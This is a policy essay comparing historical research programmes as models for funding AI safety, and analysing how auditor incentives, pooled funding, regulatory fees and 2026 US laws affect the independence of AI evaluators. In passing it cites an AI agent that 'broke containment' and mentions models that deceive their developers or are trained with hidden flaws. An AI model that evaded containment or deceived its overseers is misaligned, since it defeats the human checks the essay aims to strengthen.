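The most detailed plan of the first kind is the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). It would have the US government compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture under civilian officials. Companies could do their riskiest training only in secure, government-owned data centres cut off from outside networks. They could still sell products based on existing models, but for somewhat stronger models they would have to disclose their plans, accept audits and keep the weights closed. The venture would also let academics study the internal workings of large models, and would deliberately train some models to misbehave, which the proposal describes as too risky for a private company. The proposal does not specify who would own the models that companies trained in the government's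 data centres.

Several billion dollars would pay for many experiments with no commercial value, but it would no longer put a government ahead of technology companies. The Foundation for American Innovation thought that this much money would let the government train models beyond anything a company could justify, and so see their dangers years early. It put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and that of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money. Four technology companies have since planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, about 30 times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

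Others use the name "Manhattan Project" more loosely. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) calls for governments to fund an international "San Francisco Project" more ambitious than the wartime one. A column in the Las Vegas Review-Journal proposes funding several neglected approaches to alignment at once. The wartime project likewise tried several ways of making bomb material because nobody knew which would work. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment*, a pitch to a philanthropic fund, proposes an institute that would employ hundreds or thousands of researchers, some hired away from AI companies to slow those companies down.

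In Washington, however, the same comparisons have mostly been used to argue for American leadership in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI. An article in Lawfare the following April argued that the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model and that Apollo was a better one for achieving American leadership.

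The Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, is the closest to a programme on this scale. Scientific American quotes the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, calling it the largest marshalling of federal scientific resources since Apollo. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes funding across more than 15 agencies. However, the mission aims to use AI in science, for example to model proteins and fusion plasmas. The Washington Examiner's *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response*, an August 2026 opinion piece, cites Apollo and the Human Genome Project as precedents, but it also calls for Genesis money to protect open-ended research in fields such as biology and fusion.

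CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states founded near Geneva in 1954, appeals to people who want international control of AI, but they disagree on what to copy. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts of a CERN for AI in the literature. The strictest proposal is probably the Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Time's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* describes as the only body in the world legally allowed to do high-risk research on advanced AI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, also wants to merge the leading efforts into one secure project, though he admits that the idea has a low "policy readiness level".

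*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest institutional plan. It estimates that the institution would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, funded mainly by the EU, member countries and private partners. The institution would build its own general-purpose models and study how to make them reliable. Political representatives of the member countries would control its strategy, and their votes would be weighted partly by how much each country invests. Companies could only advise. The institution would publish its early models openly. As the models became more dangerous, it would first license the weights to approved firms and eventually run the models only on its own machines.

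The plan is also meant to make Europe's technology industry more competitive. A trustworthy model that arrives two years late might not do that, even if it satisfies safety researchers.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* (a post on LessWrong) argues that the most helpful versions of the idea, such as a pause followed by a merger of all the companies, are unrealistic. It argues that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research, and proposes starting with a treaty and then adding inspectors. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes a much smaller project, an institute of about 14 scholars to develop basic concepts for governing AI, as RAND did for nuclear strategy. At $12 million a year, the institute would cost roughly a thousandth as much as the European plan.

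### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the three billion chemical letters of human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. The NIH and the Department of Energy funded American laboratories. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, funded the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, and laboratories in France, Germany, Japan and China also took part. The laboratories divided the work largely by chromosome. The project finished in 2003, after the United States had spent about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, an average of roughly $500 million a year in today's money.

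In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome within three years and sell access to its database. Within days the Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its commitment to £205 million so that the Sanger Centre could sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. The public laboratories then sped up, and they and Celera published their drafts in the same week of February 2001.

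The public side had agreed on its data rules in Bermuda in 1996. Laboratories would post any assembled stretch of sequence longer than 1,000 letters, preferably within 24 hours, and leave it in the public domain. Neither scientists waiting to write a paper nor funders could withhold data. Celera could use all the public data, but outsiders could use Celera's data only on the company's terms.

The economist Heidi Williams measured the effect of those terms in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). She compared genes that Celera had sequenced first, and controlled until the public project sequenced them too, with genes that had been public from the start. Subsequent research and product development were 20 to 30% lower for Celera's genes. Celera's control lasted two years at most, so even a short period of restricted access can have lasting effects.

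The Human Genome Project also paid for research on its own ethical, legal and social implications, known as ELSI. James Watson, who first led the NIH's part of the project, promised 3% of the budget for this research in 1988. The NIH's share later rose to 5%, which Congress made a legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy set aside about 3%.

Critics thought the project was funding ethicists who were friendly to it. In 1992 a House committee called for an independent body because ELSI produced research without a clear way to turn it into policy. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired ELSI's advisory group, resigned in 1996 after disputes over its independence and resources. Eric Juengst, the programme's first head, defended it in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996). He preferred grants to many outside scholars over a single official commission, which might have carried more authority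 but would have heard fewer views. Defenders also credit ELSI research with contributing to the 2008 American law against genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers.

Both sides seem right. ELSI scholars could criticise the project in print but had no power to change it. Their budget, however, was much more secure than the support AI developers have offered. For example, no law required OpenAI to keep its promise of computing power to its Superalignment team. ELSI scholars also needed nothing from the laboratories they wrote about, because the genome sequence was public.

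### Sematech

In 1987, after Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips, 14 American chipmakers formed the research consortium Sematech. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, within limits, and the Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget.

Sematech first planned to develop better manufacturing methods for all its members. But these methods were among the members' most valuable secrets, and they did not want to share them with rivals. By about 1990 the consortium had turned to improving the American companies that made chipmaking equipment, which every member bought. Some members disliked the change, and LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, followed soon afterwards by Harris.

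In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) tested whether Sematech raised its members' total research spending, by making them pay for research that also helped their rivals, or lowered it, by saving them from repeating each other's experiments. They compared members with other American chipmakers before and after Sematech began in 1987, and found that members spent about $300 million a year less than they otherwise would have. This suggests that Sematech reduced duplication, but it also weakens the case for a subsidy, because firms that save money by sharing research have a good reason to pay for it themselves. The comparison is imperfect because members chose to join and may have differed from other firms.

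In 1994 Sematech's board decided to stop asking for federal money after 1996, by which time the government had spent more than $800 million. American chipmakers had regained their lead, though a trade agreement with Japan and the success of Intel's processors had also helped. Without public money, Sematech could more easily admit foreign companies.

A public AI safety programme could have the same effect on private spending. If a government pays for a better way to monitor AI agents, developers may cut their own research on monitoring. The government would still get a fair bargain if developers spent the savings on other safety work, but it would have no control over whether they did.

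### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation put the mathematician Warren Weaver in charge of its natural sciences programme. He believed that the methods of physics and chemistry could transform biology, and in the foundation's report for 1938 he called this work "molecular biology". He funded chemists such as Linus Pauling and instruments such as the ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules by spinning them. Lily Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), estimates that the foundation had spent about $25 million on molecular biology in the United States by 1959.

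Most of the scientists who won Nobel Prizes for early work on the molecular biology of the gene had at some point received Rockefeller money. This is weaker evidence that the funding helped than it looks, because a foundation that backs the most promising people will back many future winners even if its money makes no difference to them.

Historians disagree about how much credit Weaver deserves. Robert Kohler's *Partners in Science* (1991) describes Weaver and the scientists shaping the programme together. Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that the foundation mostly paid to move physicists' tools into biology and passed over more original plans, including one from Joseph Needham's circle in Cambridge. Several historians replied in the same journal in 1984, some in Weaver's defence. Kay thinks the foundation's influence was large but less innocent, because its leaders hoped a science of life would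 help manage human behaviour.

Like Rockefeller, Coefficient Giving backs a young field, AI safety, and has spent heavily on bringing people into it. Historians may one day have the same argument about whether it created the field or only funded it early. But after 1945, federal funding for American biology soon far exceeded Rockefeller's, while philanthropies still provide several times as much as governments for AI safety.

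### Where the comparisons fail

| Programme | Does the goal have a clear end? | Who owns the object of study? | Who sets the agenda? | Who may publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes, a working bomb | The US government | The US government | Few people, and only with clearance |
| Apollo | Yes, a Moon landing | Nobody owns the Moon | NASA, under a presidential deadline | NASA and its scientists |
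| CERN | No | Nobody owns particles; the laboratory owns the accelerators | Scientists, within budgets that member states set | Its scientists, under a treaty that requires publication |
| Human Genome Project | Yes, a full sequence | Nobody owned the whole genome | Public agencies and the Wellcome Trust | Everyone, usually within a day |
| Sematech | Partly, since members wanted to catch up with Japan | Member firms and their suppliers | Mostly the member firms | Members had results first |
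| Rockefeller's programme | No | Nobody | The foundation chose the field, scientists the experiments | Grantees |
| AI safety research | No | Mostly the developers | Funders and researchers, within the access they get | It depends on the contract |

AI safety has no test for when the work is finished, unlike the sequencing of the human genome. Even if a model passes every evaluation today, that is little evidence about the safety of a more capable model next year. The lack of such a test weakens the comparison with Apollo in particular. An AI safety programme with a deadline would need a smaller goal, such as a method that detects a given kind of deception at a given error rate.

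Ownership is the larger problem with these comparisons. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government started and ran the Manhattan Project and controlled the technology afterwards, whereas companies started the race to build advanced AI. Ownership weakens the genome comparison even more. The Wellcome Trust could respond to Celera with more funding because any laboratory could sequence DNA from a blood sample. If Celera had owned the only copy of the human genome, the extra money would have achieved very little. Researchers who want to study an unreleased model face that problem because its developer controls access to it. The comparisons with CERN and Rockefeller fail for the same reason. These precedents apply better to theory and to research on open-weight models.

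Sematech meets this test best, because its members owned what the consortium worked on, but it is also the least encouraging example. The members cooperated on equipment, where they did not compete, and kept their own methods private. AI developers may likewise share tests for dangerous biological knowledge sooner than details of how they train their models. Nobody asked Sematech to look for reasons why a member should not sell a chip, whereas AI safety research can involve looking for reasons not to release a model.

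MAGIC would address ownership by outlawing private development of the riskiest systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's plan doesn't settle who would own the models, but it would make companies do their riskiest training under official oversight. Petropoulos and colleagues would create a public owner, which might be reluctant to publish bad news about its own models. To guard against this, they propose a Mission Alignment Board, whose audits would be partly public and outside the managers' control. Like ELSI, the board would be funded by the project it scrutinises, but it would report to the member countries' representatives, who could replace the head of the institution.

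A government that owned the models might also restrict publication. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that developers may be unable to protect their weights from determined states without government help. That is a good reason for government involvement, but officials who worry about theft tend to classify information. The Manhattan Project's physicists, for example, had all the access they needed but could publish almost nothing.

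## Which arrangements protect independence?

An evaluator can report most freely when the developer it tests neither chooses it nor decides whether its income continues. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India supports this. However, the 2026 Illinois and California laws on AI auditors both let the developer choose its auditor.

### What an honest report costs

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Suppose a developer pays an evaluator under a contract worth V, and renews it with probability p after a favourable report and q after an unfavourable one. An honest unfavourable report then costs the evaluator (p − q) × V on average.

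Suppose p is 0.9, q is 0.5 and V is $2 million. The cost of honesty is then 0.4 × $2 million, or $800,000. This matters even if the developer threatens no one, as long as the evaluator believes that q is lower than p.

Some of the $800,000 in lost revenue would have been spent on doing the work, but a small non-profit that has already hired staff for the next contract can't cut those costs quickly.

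Paying evaluators from a central pool protects their independence only if developers cannot influence who gets the work. If the pool's managers assign work without regard to earlier findings, an evaluator has the same chance of another contract whatever she reports, so honesty costs her nothing. But if a developer can complain about an evaluator it dislikes, and the complaint lowers her chance of another $2 million contract from 0.9 to 0.7, honesty costs her an expected $400,000. The AI Safety Fund is such a pool, but the developers' own association now runs it.

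A pool also doesn't remove the conflict of interest created by an evaluator's other business. Suppose a consulting firm earns $100 million from selling services built on the developer's model, and a harsh report lowers its chance of keeping that income from 90% to 80%. The report costs the firm $10 million in expected income, and the evaluation fee hardly matters by comparison. To be independent, a firm in Accenture's position would need to give up either the evaluations or the services.

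Penalties can offset the temptation to mislead. If checkers catch a fraction d of misleading reports, and each one they catch costs the evaluator L, the expected penalty is d × L. To outweigh the $800,000 in the example, L has to exceed $8 million when d is 0.1, but only $1.6 million when d is 0.5. Few evaluators have $8 million to lose, so frequent checks are more practical than very large fines.

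### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a combination of these remedies in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Industrial plants there had to commission environmental audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. According to 3ie, which supports impact evaluations, the experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 233 moved to a new system.

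The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the pollution readings.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

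Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not.

The plants' emissions then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants). This is a moderate improvement, but the reform had changed only the auditors' incentives, not the pollution limits.

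Because the plants got all the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Random assignment and central payment might have achieved little without the repeat visits, so a government that copied only the pool could not be sure of the same result.

### What carries over to AI

AI evaluation has almost the same incentive problem. Developers, like the plants, currently choose their evaluators, and an evaluator who wants the next contract has the same reason to report results just within the limit. Competition between evaluators makes this worse, because a developer who dislikes one report can hire someone else.

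The checks are harder to copy in AI safety research. Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants against numerical limits, so a second team could test the same chimney and compare results. Researchers have no agreed unit for the risk that an AI model will deceive its developer, so two competent teams could honestly disagree about it. Nobody could calculate a bonus for accuracy without knowing the right answer.

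Some questions about AI, like a pollution reading, have answers that can be checked. If a developer promised to run a certain test before each release, for example, its records will show whether it did. For questions that depend more on judgment, a pool could train a model with a hidden flaw, give it to several evaluators without warning them, and see who reports the flaw. This would test their skill and thoroughness, but not whether they would be as frank about a real product.

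Random assignment also works less well with so few organisations. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, while only a handful of companies train frontier models and the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members. Those members have different skills, so a random draw might send a specialist in training data to assess a company's security. A public body could instead choose suitable evaluators and rotate them between developers, as long as it didn't ask the developers whom they preferred.

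Finally, the auditors in Gujarat were backed by a state regulator that could act against plants that broke the limits, which is presumably why truthful reports led to cleaner air. A developer that takes part in evaluations voluntarily can read an honest report and release the model anyway, or end the evaluator's access.

### Other safeguards

Funders and evaluators can adopt several weaker safeguards without waiting for a law.

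| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers take funded work for unfunded work | The bias itself |
| An intermediary | A donor steers or punishes a grantee directly | The intermediary may depend on the same donor, or close |
| Multi-year unconditional grants | Researchers worry about renewal every year | The worry returns as the grant ends |
| A cap on any one donor's share | One donor's departure closes the organisation | Several donors may share a source of wealth or an opinion |
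| Guaranteed publication | The funder buries a finding | The funder still chose the question or limited the evidence |
| A cooling-off period | An evaluator flatters a likely employer | She may still hope for a job later |
| Sale of the donor's shares | The donor profits if a company looks safe | The donor may still believe in the company |

Every funder and grantee should disclose who funds the work, since doing so takes almost no effort. But disclosure does not change p, q or V. It affects the evaluator only if readers trust her less once they know who pays her, and if she cares more about losing that trust than about the next contract. In AI evaluation, the readers who matter commercially are often the developers, who already knew about the payment.

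Bak-Coleman doubts that putting a charity between the companies and the evaluators removes the companies' influence. Much depends on how the charity is funded. If a donor gives it $50 million upfront and cannot reclaim any of it, the charity can support a critic of the donor for years. If the donor instead gives $10 million every January, the donor can cut the charity's budget after a report it dislikes, and the charity will know this when it chooses grantees. Annual funding through a charity can shield researchers from direct contact with the donor, but the donor's reaction can still affect their funding.

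Long grants help for a similar reason. A researcher with three years of money can publish findings her donor dislikes in the first year and still pay her staff while she looks for another donor. But the grant must be unconditional. If the donor can cancel it with a month's notice, she can only count on one month of funding. The donor must also have the money it promises, which the FTX Future Fund turned out not to have.

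A cap on any one donor's share of funding can greatly reduce an evaluator's budget. Suppose an evaluator raises $3 million a year from small donors, and a large donor offers another $3 million. With a 25% cap, the evaluator can accept only $1 million of the offer, for a total budget of $4 million instead of $6 million. If the large donor later leaves, the evaluator has $3 million either way. With the cap, it has fewer people to dismiss, but it has also gone without the work that the additional staff would have done.

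Such a cap would be impossible across the whole field at present. By Manifund's count, Coefficient Giving gave $409 million in 2025 and other philanthropies gave $157 million. If every grantee had taken at most a quarter of its philanthropic income from Coefficient, Coefficient could have given only about $52 million. A cap makes more sense for the few organisations that judge whether a model is safe to release than for a group that trains students.

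A strong guarantee of publication sets a deadline. It also limits deletions to a short list of subjects, as Anthropic's terms for METR do. However, publication clauses don't help if the researcher never saw the important evidence.

Moving a donor's shares into a charity breaks the link with the company only if the charity then sells them and buys unrelated assets. Anthropic's listing makes such sales much easier, at least once its shareholders are free to sell. A sale also protects grantees from a crash in the company's share price, so donors have a good reason to sell even if they are sure their own judgment is sound.

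A long grant that nobody can cancel probably protects the independence of a donor-funded evaluator better than any other safeguard in the table. The grant cannot give the evaluator access to the models, which only the developer or a law can provide.

### Compulsory fees

A government can also require AI developers to pay, as American regulators have for decades required nuclear power and drug companies to do.

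According to Bak-Coleman, the idea of embedded evaluators comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants and stations its own resident inspectors at every operating plant site. NRC rules require plant owners to give inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid plant staff to announce that an inspector is coming. Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access", but OpenAI picks its evaluators and can set the terms of their stay. Resident inspectors work for the government, and plant owners cannot choose them, dismiss them or edit their reports.

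The plant owners still pay for most of this. Congress requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from some excluded activities, through annual fees and hourly charges for reviews and inspections. An owner who receives a damning report owes the annual fee as before, and may owe more in hourly charges because the agency sends extra inspectors. In the earlier example's terms, p and q are both 1.

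Inspectors who are based at a site can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, although resident inspectors had worked there for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had wanted the plant to shut for inspection by the end of 2001, then agreed to a later date. Its inspector general concluded that the agency had done so largely to spare the owner the expense. The agency had come to worry about the owner's finances even though its inspectors' salaries did not depend on the owner.

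Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, when Congress introduced them to speed up reviews. An application that includes clinical data now costs more than $4 million, whether or not the agency approves the drug. The fees fund a large part of the FDA's drug reviews, and in return the agency commits to deadlines.

Critics say these fees have themselves made the FDA dependent on the industry. The law that permits them expires every five years, and the agency negotiates its goals with the industry before each renewal. If the law lapsed, the FDA would have to find other money or lose many of its reviewers, so its position is somewhat like that of an evaluator whose contract is ending. The review deadlines may also have affected its decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety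 problems than other drugs, though the FDA disputed their analysis.

This dependence is still much weaker than the kind a private contract creates, because one company cannot withhold its fee over a decision it dislikes. To change the agency's income, it has to persuade Congress, where patients and doctors can argue against the change.

A 0.1% levy on AI developers' revenue would raise $100 million a year if their combined revenue were $100 billion. That is ten times the annual budget of the American testing centre. But the regulator would depend on a few companies for its funding. If the largest paid half the levy and the regulator delayed its next model, the company's revenue might fall, which would reduce the regulator's budget. A flat fee, or a levy based on the previous few years' revenue, would reduce this risk.

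### What the 2026 laws require

The American laws and bills of 2026 forbid payments that depend on the auditor's findings, but not the hope of another contract.

| Measure | Who must hire an auditor | Who chooses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Whoever wants an assessment | The assessed party may pay market rates |
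| California AB 1405 | Nobody; it regulates auditors | Whoever wants or needs an audit | The audited party may pay reasonable compensation |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Large frontier developers, with further duties for very large ones | The developer | The developer pays for the audit |

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire a third-party auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results.

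These rules stop a developer from paying $2 million for a good report and $1 million for a bad one. The developer can still pay $2 million for either and then hire a different firm the next year, so the full $800,000 in the earlier example remains. The Act's definitions also don't explain what a "financial interest" is. Shares surely count, but a consulting partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic might not.

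The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in part. The developer may require the auditor to read these on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state. The developer can redact only to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with the law, and must describe each redaction and give the reason for it as far as those concerns permit.

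The audit assesses whether the developer has met its legal duties, such as following its published safety framework. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. But the narrow scope makes the auditor's work easier to check, because a second auditor can compare the same promises with the same records.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September. SB 813 passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). It creates the status of independent verification organisation for auditors the state designates as expert in judging AI risks. The state has until 2028 to write the criteria and the procedures for suspending an organisation. A designated organisation must not depend on the assessed company for its operations or management. It must also report relevant changes in its funding each year, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB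 813* (2026).

Developers don't have to hire any of these organisations. But in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. That gives developers a reason to buy audits, and perhaps to look for a lenient auditor. The threat of suspension will discourage auditors from being lenient only if the state checks their work.

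AB 1405 is stricter than Illinois's law about personal and business ties. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with California law on AI must register with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. This broader wording would be more likely to cover a consulting partnership. Auditors also may not assess their own work, so a firm that had helped a developer debug a training run, as Goodfire is to do for OpenAI, could not then audit that run.

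The legislature weakened the bill's cooling-off rule before passing it. The 2025 version, described in the California Legislature's *AB 1405* analysis, barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The law as passed only forbids them to seek, negotiate or accept a job there while they are taking part in the audit, so they can approach the company as soon as their work on the audit ends. An audit firm must also wait 12 months before it assigns a former employee of the company to audit matters that the employee worked on in a substantial role. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

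Anthropic and OpenAI supported the two California laws, according to CNBC. A careful company may want its rivals to face outside checks, so this support doesn't prove that the laws are weak. But neither law requires a developer to hire anyone or sets up the pooled or government funding that Anthropic says it would prefer in the long run.

Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July. It would require audits of large frontier developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Smaller frontier developers would still have to publish reports on their new models and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A very large developer is one with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. It would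 have to retain a federally licensed verification organisation, according to the text published by Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

This organisation would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, which Illinois does not require of its auditors. It would set its own reporting schedule, with a report at least every six months. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it before officials read it. The report would also have to describe any important limits on the organisation's access.

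Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods, and that the government can revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers could depend on the big developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". He is right about the danger, but a licence only partly removes it. Losing a licence is a heavy penalty, so L is large, but d may be very small, because a verifier can miss a rare danger for years before anything goes wrong. The developer can also choose among the licensed verifiers, and will notice which of them write the most lenient reports.

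The bill has not become law. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won both houses in November, but any bill the present Congress does not pass by early January must start again in the next one.

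A new version could adopt the main lesson from Gujarat with a fairly small change. Under the July text, a federal official already licenses the verifiers and collects registration fees from large developers. Congress could let the same official assign verifiers to developers and raise the fees to cover the assessments.
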